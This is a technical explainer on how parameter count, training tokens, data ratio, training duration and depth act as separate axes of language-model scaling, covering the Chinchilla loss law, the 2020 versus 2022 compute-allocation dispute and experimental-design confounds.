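# Parameter Count, Data Ratio, Training Duration and Depth as Separate Axes of Scale

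## The variables that make up scale

In deep learning, "scale" means the size of a neural network and the amount of training it gets. For language models, these two variables predict performance so regularly that developers fit equations to small training runs and use the equations to plan runs costing millions of dollars. This regularity is also why so much research is done on small models. A university group can train a network with a hundred million parameters, study its behavior, and hope the results carry over to networks a thousand times larger.

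Whether a finding from a small model carries over to a larger one depends partly on what "larger" means. A small research model has fewer parameters than a frontier model, and it usually also has fewer layers and was trained on less text for fewer steps. If the two models behave differently, any of these differences could be the reason, and plotting the behaviour against parameter count does not show which.

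### How the quantities fit together

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *parameter count*, N, is the number of parameters in the model. The number of *training tokens*, D, is how many tokens the model processes during training, counting a token each time it is processed. Dividing D by N gives *tokens per parameter*, or the data ratio.

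*Unique tokens*, U, are the distinct tokens available before any repeat, and an *epoch* is one full pass over them. Four epochs over 50 billion unique tokens give D = 200 billion. Real mixtures rarely repeat every source the same number of times. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, with 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only 13% of the available GitHub code. A repeated token improves a model less than a fresh one, so two runs with equal D and different U are not equivalent.

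Training proceeds in *steps*. At each step the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, takes a *batch* of text and updates every weight once. D is therefore the batch size in tokens times the number of steps, so "trained for longer" can mean more tokens or more steps. Doubling the batch size doubles D if the number of steps is fixed, but halves the number of steps if D is fixed. The size of the updates also changes during the run, following a *learning-rate schedule* that usually decays towards the end. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model ends up noticeably worse when its schedule is planned for over 25% more steps than the run takes. So a snapshot taken 2 billion tokens into a 300-billion-token run differs from a finished 2-billion-token run, even with the same N and D.

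*Depth* and *width* describe how the parameters are arranged. A transformer, the standard architecture, carries one vector per token through a stack of layers; depth is the number of layers and width is the length of the vector. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, set out the usual way of counting. In each layer, the attention block, which moves information between token positions, has four matrices of width × width. The feed-forward block has two more, leading to and from a hidden layer that is typically four times as wide, and these add 8 × width². Altogether:

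$$N \approx 12 \times \text{depth} \times \text{width}^2$$

Models with different depths and widths can have the same parameter count. By this formula, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has about 85 million parameters, and so does one with 48 layers and a width of 384, or one with 3 layers and a width of 1,536.

It also leaves out the embedding tables, which hold one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. These hardly matter in a large model but can be most of a small one. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, trained a 60-million-parameter model of which embeddings make up 55%. For that model, 400 tokens per non-embedding parameter is about 180 tokens per parameter when embeddings are counted. The choice also affects fitted equations. When Huang and colleagues counted all parameters, the exponent describing how loss falls with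 size moved from 0.11 to 0.24, and the fit was about as good either way. The exponent changes because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain, adding a fixed number of parameters to every model distorts the small ones far more than the large ones and so bends the curve. Overcounting every model by the same percentage would only rescale a constant.

The cost of training follows from N and D. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out the update afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

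$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Hoffmann and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10%.

Setting any two of N, D, D/N and C determines the other two. An experiment therefore cannot increase N while keeping both D and D/N constant. Anyone who reports "the effect of model size" has chosen, perhaps without noticing, which of the other variables to let change.

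### The loss law

The standard way of writing down what N and D each contribute comes from the Chinchilla study. Its measure is pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error on text, in nats. A loss of 3.5 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 3% on (geometric) average, and 2.1 nats to about 12%. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses to

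$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18%.

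Those constants are known to be flawed because the optimizer behind the original fit stopped too early and the original paper rounded the exponents enough to bias predictions. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in that paper and refitted the law, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The correction is relevant to the dispute over how to split a compute budget and also changes the diagnosis of individual models, as a worked example shows. Losses here are in nats.

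| Model and data | D/N | Size term, published | Data term, published | Loss, published | Size term, refitted | Data term, refitted | Loss, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M parameters, 2B tokens | 20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 3.49 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 3.44 |
| 100M parameters, 200B tokens | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| 10B parameters, 200B tokens | 20 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

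For the 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens, the size and data terms are both large, with the data term somewhat larger. Training the same model on a hundred times more text shrinks the data term sharply but leaves the size term unchanged, so size becomes the bottleneck. By the published constants, even unlimited text could not bring this model's loss below 2.46 nats, whereas the 10-billion-parameter model reaches 2.13 on the same 200 billion tokens.

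For that larger model, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.13, but they divide it differently between size and data. With the published constants, the data term is nearly twice the size term, which would mean that the model needs more text. With the refitted constants, the two terms are equal, and doubling either N or D would save the same 0.034 nats. A fit can therefore predict the total loss correctly even if it divides that loss wrongly between the two terms.

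The middle row of the table is also uncertain, because 2,000 tokens per parameter is far outside the range that the Chinchilla runs covered. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000. Loss kept falling throughout that range, but more slowly than a law fitted at ordinary ratios predicts, and none of their fitted curves matched the long runs of their 150-million-parameter model well. The true loss of a 100-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens is therefore probably slightly higher than the table gives, which strengthens the conclusion that size limits this model.

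The Chinchilla law has no separate terms for depth and width, so it treats all networks with the same N alike, whatever their shape. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) replaces the single size term with one term for width and one for depth. Fitted to the openly released Pythia models, this form gives a best width-to-depth ratio of about 37, give or take 7. By that estimate, a network that is very narrow or very wide for its depth wastes some of its parameters.

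### Three kinds of model suite

Most studies of scale use a suite, which is a set of models of increasing size that share an architecture and a training recipe. There are three common ways to decide how much text to train each model on.

The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. This design suits questions about N at constant D, but the data ratio falls as the models grow, from about 4,300 tokens per parameter at 70 million to 25 at 12 billion. The smallest model is heavily *overtrained*, meaning that it saw many more tokens per parameter than the *compute-optimal* ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a model's training compute (about 20 by the Chinchilla estimate). The largest is close to that ratio. A property that appears only in the larger Pythia models might need their capacity, or it might equally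 be one that fades under heavy overtraining. The commercial models of the early 2020s ended up with the same design. Hoffmann and colleagues listed GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), both at 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) at 270 billion. These models became more *undertrained* as they grew, with 1.7, 1.1 and 0.5 tokens per parameter respectively.

Other suites hold the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, so N and D grow in proportion. Cerebras-GPT runs from 111 million to 13 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the DataDecide suite uses 100. Between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, N and D both grow 117-fold. By the Chinchilla constants, slightly more than half of the resulting fall in loss comes from the extra text (55% with the published constants, 51% with the refitted ones), but a plot of loss against parameter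 count would make all of it look like an effect of size.

The confusion also gets into the fitting of the law itself. If D = kN for every run, the law becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{Bk^{-\beta}}{N^{\beta}}$$

and when α and β are nearly equal, as they tend to be, the last two terms have almost the same shape. The data pin down their sum and say next to nothing about A and B separately. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved this for four forms of the law and then tested it by training about 1,900 small models, of 5 to 77 million parameters. Designs that spread N and D freely predicted held-out models better than designs confined to a set of constant ratios in 97.3% of comparisons. The same team checked 24 published experimental designs for whether their ratios varied enough, and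 13 fell short. Most of these missed by a modest margin, which leaves the split between size and data poorly determined without making the fits useless.

The remaining option is to hold compute constant. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained models of many sizes within each, using less text for larger models so that 6ND stayed constant. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because small models have too little capacity and large ones train on too little text. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget. This is the right method for deciding how to divide a budget, but it is as confounded as the others for attributing an effect to size, since larger models train on fewer tokens.

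How much the choice matters is clear from growing one model in all three ways. Start with 100 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, at a predicted loss of 2.75, and multiply N by a hundred (published constants throughout):

| Held constant | The 10B model trains on | D/N | Predicted loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200B | 20 | 2.13 | −0.61 |
| Ratio | 20T | 2,000 | 1.93 | −0.82 |
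| Compute | 2B | 0.2 | 2.87 | +0.13 |

The same hundredfold increase in size can help a good deal, help even more, or do harm. If anything, the bottom row understates the loss, because among the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the five with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, had losses well above the fitted law's predictions.

### A current example

Confounds of this sort also appear in papers on other subjects. A model's *hidden states*, the vectors passed between its layers, contain enough information to reconstruct the user's prompt, which is a risk if a service stores them. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) proposes a new architecture, the split-memory transformer, which makes its predictions from a narrow slice of each hidden state. Noise added to the rest can then hide the prompt without ruining the output. The design is somewhat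 less accurate, and an obvious question is whether that gap shrinks as models grow.

Bell trained split-memory models at four sizes alongside conventional baselines. Every run lasted 20,000 steps with batches of 32 sequences of 256 tokens, or 164 million tokens in total. The loss penalty relative to the baseline grew with model size, from 1.18 nats at 30 million parameters to 1.57 at 90 million, 2.00 at 300 million and 2.15 at 1 billion.

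The architecture's apparent penalty at scale coincides with a fall in the data ratio, from about 5.5 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest. Bell notes that all the models are severely undertrained, the largest disproportionately so, and that a compute-optimal run at 1 billion parameters would need about 20 billion tokens, over a hundred times what the model of that size received. Under the Chinchilla constants, the data term of the loss is about 2.1 nats at 164 million tokens, while the size term for a 1-billion-parameter model is under 0.4. At the largest sizes, the experiment therefore mostly measures how the two architectures perform when text is scarce. Bell leaves open whether the penalty would close with adequate data.

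Parameter count is also a confound. The baselines have the same width as the split-memory models but more parameters, and the gap grows with size, from 34 million against 30 million for the smallest models to 1.65 billion against 956 million for the largest. Some of the widening penalty may reflect this growing gap.

Bell also varied the number of steps at 90 million parameters. The privacy score, which measures how much better well-aimed noise protects the hidden states than uniform noise does, was 46.5 after 5,000 steps, 9.9 after 20,000 and 31.1 after 80,000. These differences could be a real effect of training duration with N unchanged, or they could be luck, because three runs of 20,000 steps that differed only in their random starting point scored 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4. Bell ran the other sizes only once each, and the apparent rise in the privacy score with size, from 9.8 to 23.4, is within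 the same run-to-run variation.

### Where real models sit

How far small research models are from deployed ones depends on what developers do in practice, and recent figures are available on this. Huang and colleagues reviewed the reports on 257 base models (models that have been pretrained but not tuned further) whose developers state both N and D.

| Type and size | Median training tokens per parameter | Multiple of 20 |
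|---|---|---|
| Dense, below 1B | about 6,800 | 340 |
| Dense, 1B to 10B | 1,040 | 52 |
| Dense, 10B to 100B | 210 | 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter | 82 |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it has two parameter counts, total and active. The active count is a fraction of the total, so the data ratio is correspondingly lower per total parameter than per active parameter.

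Every category is far above 20 tokens per parameter because developers pay to run a model as well as to train it. A compute-optimal model takes the least compute to train for its quality, but running a model takes about 2N operations per token for as long as it stays in service. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead cuts the total compute by 17%. Heavier use favors smaller models trained for longer.

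A small model's ratio of training tokens to parameters can be lower or higher than a frontier model's. A research model trained on the textbook 20 tokens per parameter is undertrained relative to a typical model of 10 to 100 billion parameters, which gets ten times as much text per parameter. A sub-billion model downloaded from a public repository has probably seen more tokens per parameter than the larger class, by a factor of some 32 at the median. Pythia includes both cases, since its 70-million-parameter model, at 4,300 tokens per parameter, is not far from the norm for its size, while its 12-billion model, at 25, has about an eighth of the norm for its size. The count leaves out developers who publish neither number, so the ratios of the most capable closed models are uncertain. There is little reason to expect them to be near 20, since those models also serve enormous numbers of requests.

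### What it means for an effect to depend on one variable

An effect depends on a variable if it changes when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. Because N, D and D/N are linked, we have to specify which ones stayed fixed. "Depends on N at constant D" and "depends on N at constant D/N" are different claims, and both can be true with effects of different sizes.

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues varied model size and unique tokens per parameter separately. They were testing latent feedback, a technique that passes the top-layer state of each token into the input for the next one. This uses more compute per training token, so they compared it with an ordinary transformer that spends the same compute on more epochs. With a budget of two transformer epochs and 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, latent feedback needs about 8% more compute to reach the same loss, and this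 hardly changes between 60 million and 778 million parameters. With the size at 60 million and the ratio raised to 400, it saves 48%. The benefit depends on the data ratio and, within this range, barely on size. Someone who tested every size only at a ratio of 12.5 could have concluded that the technique fails at every scale.

The level at which the other variables are held fixed also matters. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size (N) and data (D), so going from 2 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers loss by 0.74 nats for a model of any size. Newer fits suggest that the benefit of extra data depends on N. *Skaling* (Videau and colleagues, 2026) couples the two terms to allow for this. On one large grid of runs, the coupling roughly halved the prediction error within the fitted range and cut it by two-thirds when extrapolating to larger models, though the advantage nearly vanished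 at the far corner of the grid, where both N and D were large. Huang and colleagues found that adding the terms left about three times the error of a coupled form in which the larger shortfall, whether of parameters or data, dominates. If that is right, a small model that is already short of capacity gains less from extra text than the additive law predicts, and a data effect measured at one model size needs to be checked at others.

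Varying N and D independently takes a lot of compute, but it can separate effects that would be confounded if the two always grew together. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of models of up to about a billion parameters while simulating chips that randomly drop parts of a calculation. They fitted separate size and data terms at each fault rate. Models trained with the faults lost a growing share of their useful capacity as N increased, up to a critical size, and then began to regain it. For ordinary models, which were trained on perfect hardware and then run on faulty hardware, training on more tokens could make them worse past a certain fault rate. In a suite with a constant data ratio, the larger ordinary models would also have been trained on more tokens, so their fragility could easily have been mistaken for an effect of size.

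## Dividing compute between parameters and data

In 2020, the published advice was to put most of any extra training compute into a larger model. Two years later, researchers at another laboratory concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate. Both teams had trained transformers on web text and measured the same kind of loss. They reached different conclusions mostly because of how the first team counted the parameters in its smallest models and how it trained them.

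Both answers are power laws. If the best parameter count grows as

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}$$

then the best number of tokens grows as $C^{1-a}$, because C ≈ 6ND. An exponent of 0.5 keeps tokens per parameter constant at every budget. With a higher exponent, the ratio falls as budgets grow.

### The 2020 answer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They excluded embeddings because this merged the separate loss curves of networks with different depths into one. Nearly every run lasted 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens in all. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps (the *warmup*), then decayed along a cosine curve to zero at the last step.

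Kaplan et al. (2020) recorded the loss throughout each run and, for a given compute budget, picked the model with the lowest loss after using that much compute, rather than training a new model for each budget. Using a single batch size for all models wastes compute on the small ones, so they also estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small enough batch. After this adjustment, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.73. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that model size may matter more than the amount of data.

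Kaplan and colleagues also warned that two of their fitted trends would eventually conflict. Compute-efficient training used data growing as $C^{0.26}$, while avoiding overfitting required data growing as about $C^{0.54}$. They estimated that the trends would meet at around 10²⁴ FLOPs, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Gopher was trained with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, within a factor of two of the estimated compute.

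Developers followed the advice, but not exactly. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters), Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, despite their different sizes. LaMDA (137 billion parameters) was trained on 168 billion tokens. For Gopher's compute budget, the 2020 formula gives a model of about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, a higher ratio of parameters to tokens than any of these models had.

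### The 2022 answer

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. First they trained each model size four times, with learning-rate schedules of different lengths, and traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute. That gave 0.50. The constant-compute comparison gave 0.49. The third estimate came from the fitted loss law. Minimizing that law at fixed compute leads to the condition

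$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

so D must grow as $N^{\alpha/\beta}$, C grows as $N^{1+\alpha/\beta}$, and the exponent is

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The published constants give an exponent of 0.46, which is lower than the other two estimates. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raises it to 0.51, in line with the others.

For Gopher's budget, the first method recommends 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, so Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla close to those figures. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 subjects. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly changed tokenizer and a different mix of the same data sources, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the new allocation. A smaller comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs also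 favored the new allocation. This more or less settled the practical question of how to divide compute, but it was still unclear why the earlier study had reached such a different result.

### Learning-rate schedules

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning-rate schedule contributed to the 2020 conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The 2020 runs decayed their learning rate over 131 billion tokens, so a loss measured after 5 billion came from a model still training at nearly the full rate. This made short runs look worse than they would have if the learning rate had finished decaying by the time they ended.

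Two groups tested the idea independently. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt the 2020 study with over 900 training runs. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, relied mainly on algebra, which they checked on very small models. Neither group found that the schedule explains much.

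A flaw in the training setup changes the exponent only if it hurts results more at some compute budgets than at others. Porian and colleagues point out that at the 2020 study's budgets it was never best to train on more than 10 billion tokens. At that point, a cosine schedule set for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so all the measurements that mattered came from runs whose learning rate had barely decayed. When they gave every run a schedule of the right length, having already fixed other problems, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. In Pearce and Song's experiments with tiny models, using several schedule lengths per model instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas the hypothesis implies that it should fall.

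Porian and colleagues found that decay lowers the loss substantially and that the benefit grows with compute, but decay has little effect on which model size is best.

### Leaving embeddings out of the count

When the ratio of width to depth is fixed, the number of parameters in a model's layers grows as the cube of its width, while the number in its embedding table grows only in proportion to width. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the parameter count slightly too low for a large model and far too low for a small one.

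This biases the exponent upwards. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that with 1,000 times the compute the best model is 32 times as large, but the count misses 90% of the smallest model's parameters and 10% of the largest's. Because compute is calculated as 6ND, undercounting N reduces each model's apparent compute by the same factor as its apparent size. The best size then seems to grow 285-fold over a 9,000-fold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of 0.62.

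Pearce and Song worked this out properly. From the list of Chinchilla model shapes they fitted a relation between total parameters and non-embedding parameters,

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{layers}} + \omega N_{\text{layers}}^{1/3}, \qquad \omega \approx 47{,}500$$

by which embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million parameters in its layers. They put this into the Chinchilla loss law and solved for the best size again, this time in non-embedding terms. The answer is no longer a power law, because the exponent depends on where one looks. With the refitted constants, their formula gives about 0.76 for the very smallest models. It rises to 0.98 near 2 million non-embedding parameters, then falls to 0.61 at 100 million and 0.53 at 1.5 billion. Anyone who fits a single straight line through all of that gets some average of it.

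To estimate the average exponent, Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, roughly the 2020 range. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. So even if parameters and data should grow equally, the 2020 team's model sizes and way of counting would have produced an exponent very close to 0.73.

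They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. The agreement is striking, but the models are unusual. The smallest was nearly all embedding, because an embedding table of width 16 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens already uses 0.8 million parameters. The simulation has a similar weakness, since it applies a law fitted to models with at least tens of millions of parameters to models with under a thousand. Pearce and Song present the way parameters are counted as the main cause, and say that differences in datasets, tokenizers and warmup periods probably mattered less.

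### Rebuilding the 2020 study step by step

Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 study's result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time. They trained 16 model sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters on two web datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, at budgets up to about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They first aimed to reproduce the study's raw exponent of 0.88, from before the batch-size adjustment.

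| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020, no batch-size adjustment | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer included in the count | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
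| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

Each row keeps the fixes above it, except that the last goes back to a constant learning rate.

The output layer turns the final vector for each token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the input embedding table. Looking up an input embedding takes almost no compute, but the output layer requires a full matrix multiplication for every token. Leaving it out understated the compute of the largest models by roughly 10% and of the smallest by roughly 90%. This is the same counting problem that Pearce and Song identified, limited to the parameters that use significant compute.

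The warmup was a separate mistake. It lasted 3,000 steps, which is 1.57 billion tokens at the 2020 batch size. For a small model on a small budget, that is at least about as much text as it should see in total, so the model reached that total while the learning rate was still rising. At low budgets, smaller models with extra tokens therefore came out best in the fits because they got past the warmup. Beyond that point, the best number of tokens grew slowly, so nearly all the extra compute appeared to belong in parameters and the exponent came out high. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed period with a warmup of one token per parameter.

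Porian and colleagues adjusted the optimizer settings last. With half a million tokens per batch, a small model trained on its optimal number of tokens takes only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. They tuned the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters and extended the trend to larger ones. The exponent then matched 0.5 within the error of the fit, and extrapolating to Chinchilla's compute budget gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

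They also got an exponent of 0.717, close to the published 0.73, by restoring the miscounted output layer and the long warmup while keeping the tuned optimizer settings. They kept the tuning because it plays the same role as the 2020 team's adjustment for batch size. Tuning lowers the exponent by about 0.12 when it is the first fix and by 0.10 when it is the last, so the effects of the fixes are nearly additive.

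The long warmup and oversized batches made small models look worse than they were, while the missing output layer made them appear to use less compute than they did. These errors nearly cancel in a plot of lowest loss against compute, where the curve from the uncorrected setup lies almost on top of the fully corrected one. Checking the study's loss predictions would therefore not have revealed that it divided the budget wrongly, which helps explain why nobody noticed earlier.

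Porian and colleagues tuned their optimizer settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at issue, which could bias the results toward it. They reply that the original settings already favored high ratios at small scale, because only long runs had enough steps, so tuning specifically for high ratios would gain little. The settings also carried over to the second dataset without retuning. An analysis of their existing sweeps suggested a small effect, but they did not run the full search over sizes and ratios that would settle the question.

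Both 2024 accounts attribute part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73 to how parameters were counted, but they differ on how much. Pearce and Song attribute much of it to counting at small model sizes, and their simulation produces a gap at least as large from counting and small sizes alone. In the table above, counting accounts for about 0.13 to 0.16 of the gap and warmup for another 0.10. Much of this difference probably comes from the range of model sizes, since the simulation includes models that are almost entirely embeddings, while the smallest model in the reproduction has 5 million parameters. The reproduction deserves more weight because it used real training runs at about the 2020 study's compute, a thousand times more than the tiny-model experiments. According to the reproduction, all these problems also fade with scale, because the output layer becomes negligible, any fixed warmup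 becomes a small part of training, and tuning matters less.

### How much tuning small models need

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from that last observation. It argues that scaling laws hold even for models below about 100 million parameters, where many researchers had concluded that they are unreliable. According to the paper, the laws hold there only for well-tuned models, and hardly anyone tunes small models enough to see them.

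They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 and 134 million, and tested them at 268 million. At each size they drew hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) at random and kept the best results. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

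The reason is that good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of coming that close for the smaller model and about a 73% chance for the larger. A search with few tries overstates the loss of small models more than that of large ones, which bends the curve.

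Counting conventions, in contrast, made little difference. Lourie and colleagues tried six, which differed in whether they counted input embeddings, the output layer and the cost of attention over long contexts, and all six gave a reasonable scaling law. This appears to contradict both accounts from 2024.

However, the 2024 studies examined which exponent a convention implies for dividing compute, while Lourie and colleagues tested how well the fitted law predicts the loss of held-out models. A law can predict loss equally well under two conventions and still imply different allocations, just as Huang and colleagues saw a size exponent more than double with no change in the quality of fit. The size range matters again, since no model here has fewer than 4 million parameters.

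The results on learning-rate decay differ in the same way. Decay cut the error on the 268-million-parameter test by 98%, but Porian and colleagues did not need it because they had to find only the best model size, not its exact loss. The results on tuning do not conflict. Pearce and Song also found that using one learning rate for all five of their models raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58 when they counted every parameter.

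Settings fitted to larger models can be wrong for smaller ones. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) tested a published formula for the best learning rate, which its developers had fitted to models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters. On models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters, the formula's learning rate was typically four times too high. They used a narrow dataset of children's stories and one random seed, so the factor of four may not be general. Still, a study that applied the formula across all sizes would handicap its smallest models, much as the 2020 warmup did.

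Thorough tuning takes relatively little compute at small scale. If data grows in step with parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. But tuning cannot make extrapolation to much larger scales reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss law to separate samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because each implied a different irreducible loss (the E in the law). When they compared two transformer designs, which one eventually came out ahead depended on whether they fitted a separate E for each design or one E for both.

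### When every run has the same ratio

After 2022, 20 tokens per parameter became a common recipe for research models. That created a new difficulty, because a study that trains every model at one ratio has no way of checking whether the ratio is right. As Kricheli and colleagues show, the size and data terms, which have almost the same shape when D = kN, merge completely if the two exponents are equal:

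$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kN)^{\alpha}} = E + \frac{A + Bk^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Any A and B with the same sum $A + Bk^{-\alpha}$ then fit the runs equally well.

Two scaling laws can agree at one ratio of tokens to parameters and differ at others. As an invented example, let both exponents be 0.35 and k be 20. One law has A = 500 and B = 2,000, and another has A = 1,000 and B = 573. They predict the same loss for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, but their predictions differ by 0.63 nats for a 100-million-parameter model trained at 2,000 tokens per parameter. The compute-optimal ratio is 52 tokens per parameter under the first law and 0.2 under the second.

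Real exponents are not exactly equal, so a fit can in principle separate the two terms. Along a fixed ratio, however, it can do so only because one term shrinks slightly faster than the other as models grow. With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the relative size of the two terms changes by just 18% over a 15-fold range of model sizes, and with the refitted exponents it changes by 5%. A little noise in the losses can hide a change that small, and a larger A can then be offset by a smaller B with almost no effect on the fit. Kricheli and colleagues prove that as the gap between the exponents closes, the uncertainty in A, relative to that in the combined coefficient, grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap. On their own set of model sizes, with all five constants free, the interval for A was around 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

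Their experiment with about 1,900 small models compared two ways of choosing runs. One used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other used a grid of 10 model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, so that the ratio varied freely. They fitted four forms of the law on five text collections and tested both designs on the same held-out models. The fixed-ratio design fitted its own training runs better, but the grid predicted the held-out models better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons and cut the typical error by a third. The grid's advantage was smaller on held-out models that continued the fixed ratios, where it predicted better 72% of the time.

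The proof does not cover the 97.3% result, because it concerns a single ratio and the losing design had 12. The 1,500 comparisons also reuse the same training runs with different random starts for the fitting procedure, so they are far from independent. When Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs and looked only at designs with too little variety by their criterion, the grid's win rate for the Chinchilla law was 68.5%, and close to half on two specialized text collections. In a preliminary test at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the grid won 19 out of 30, which could be due to chance.

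They screened 206 candidates from published work and found 24 that fitted a law in both N and D and reported enough to reconstruct the design. Thirteen of these designs failed the test, including three that used a single ratio. The Chinchilla runs passed with more than five times the required variation, so this problem does not undermine the 2022 answer. The ladder of small models behind the OLMo project, trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, had about half the required variation. The test is approximate. Runs split between ratios of 20 and 100 fail by its formula but pass under an exact calculation for one set of ten model sizes.

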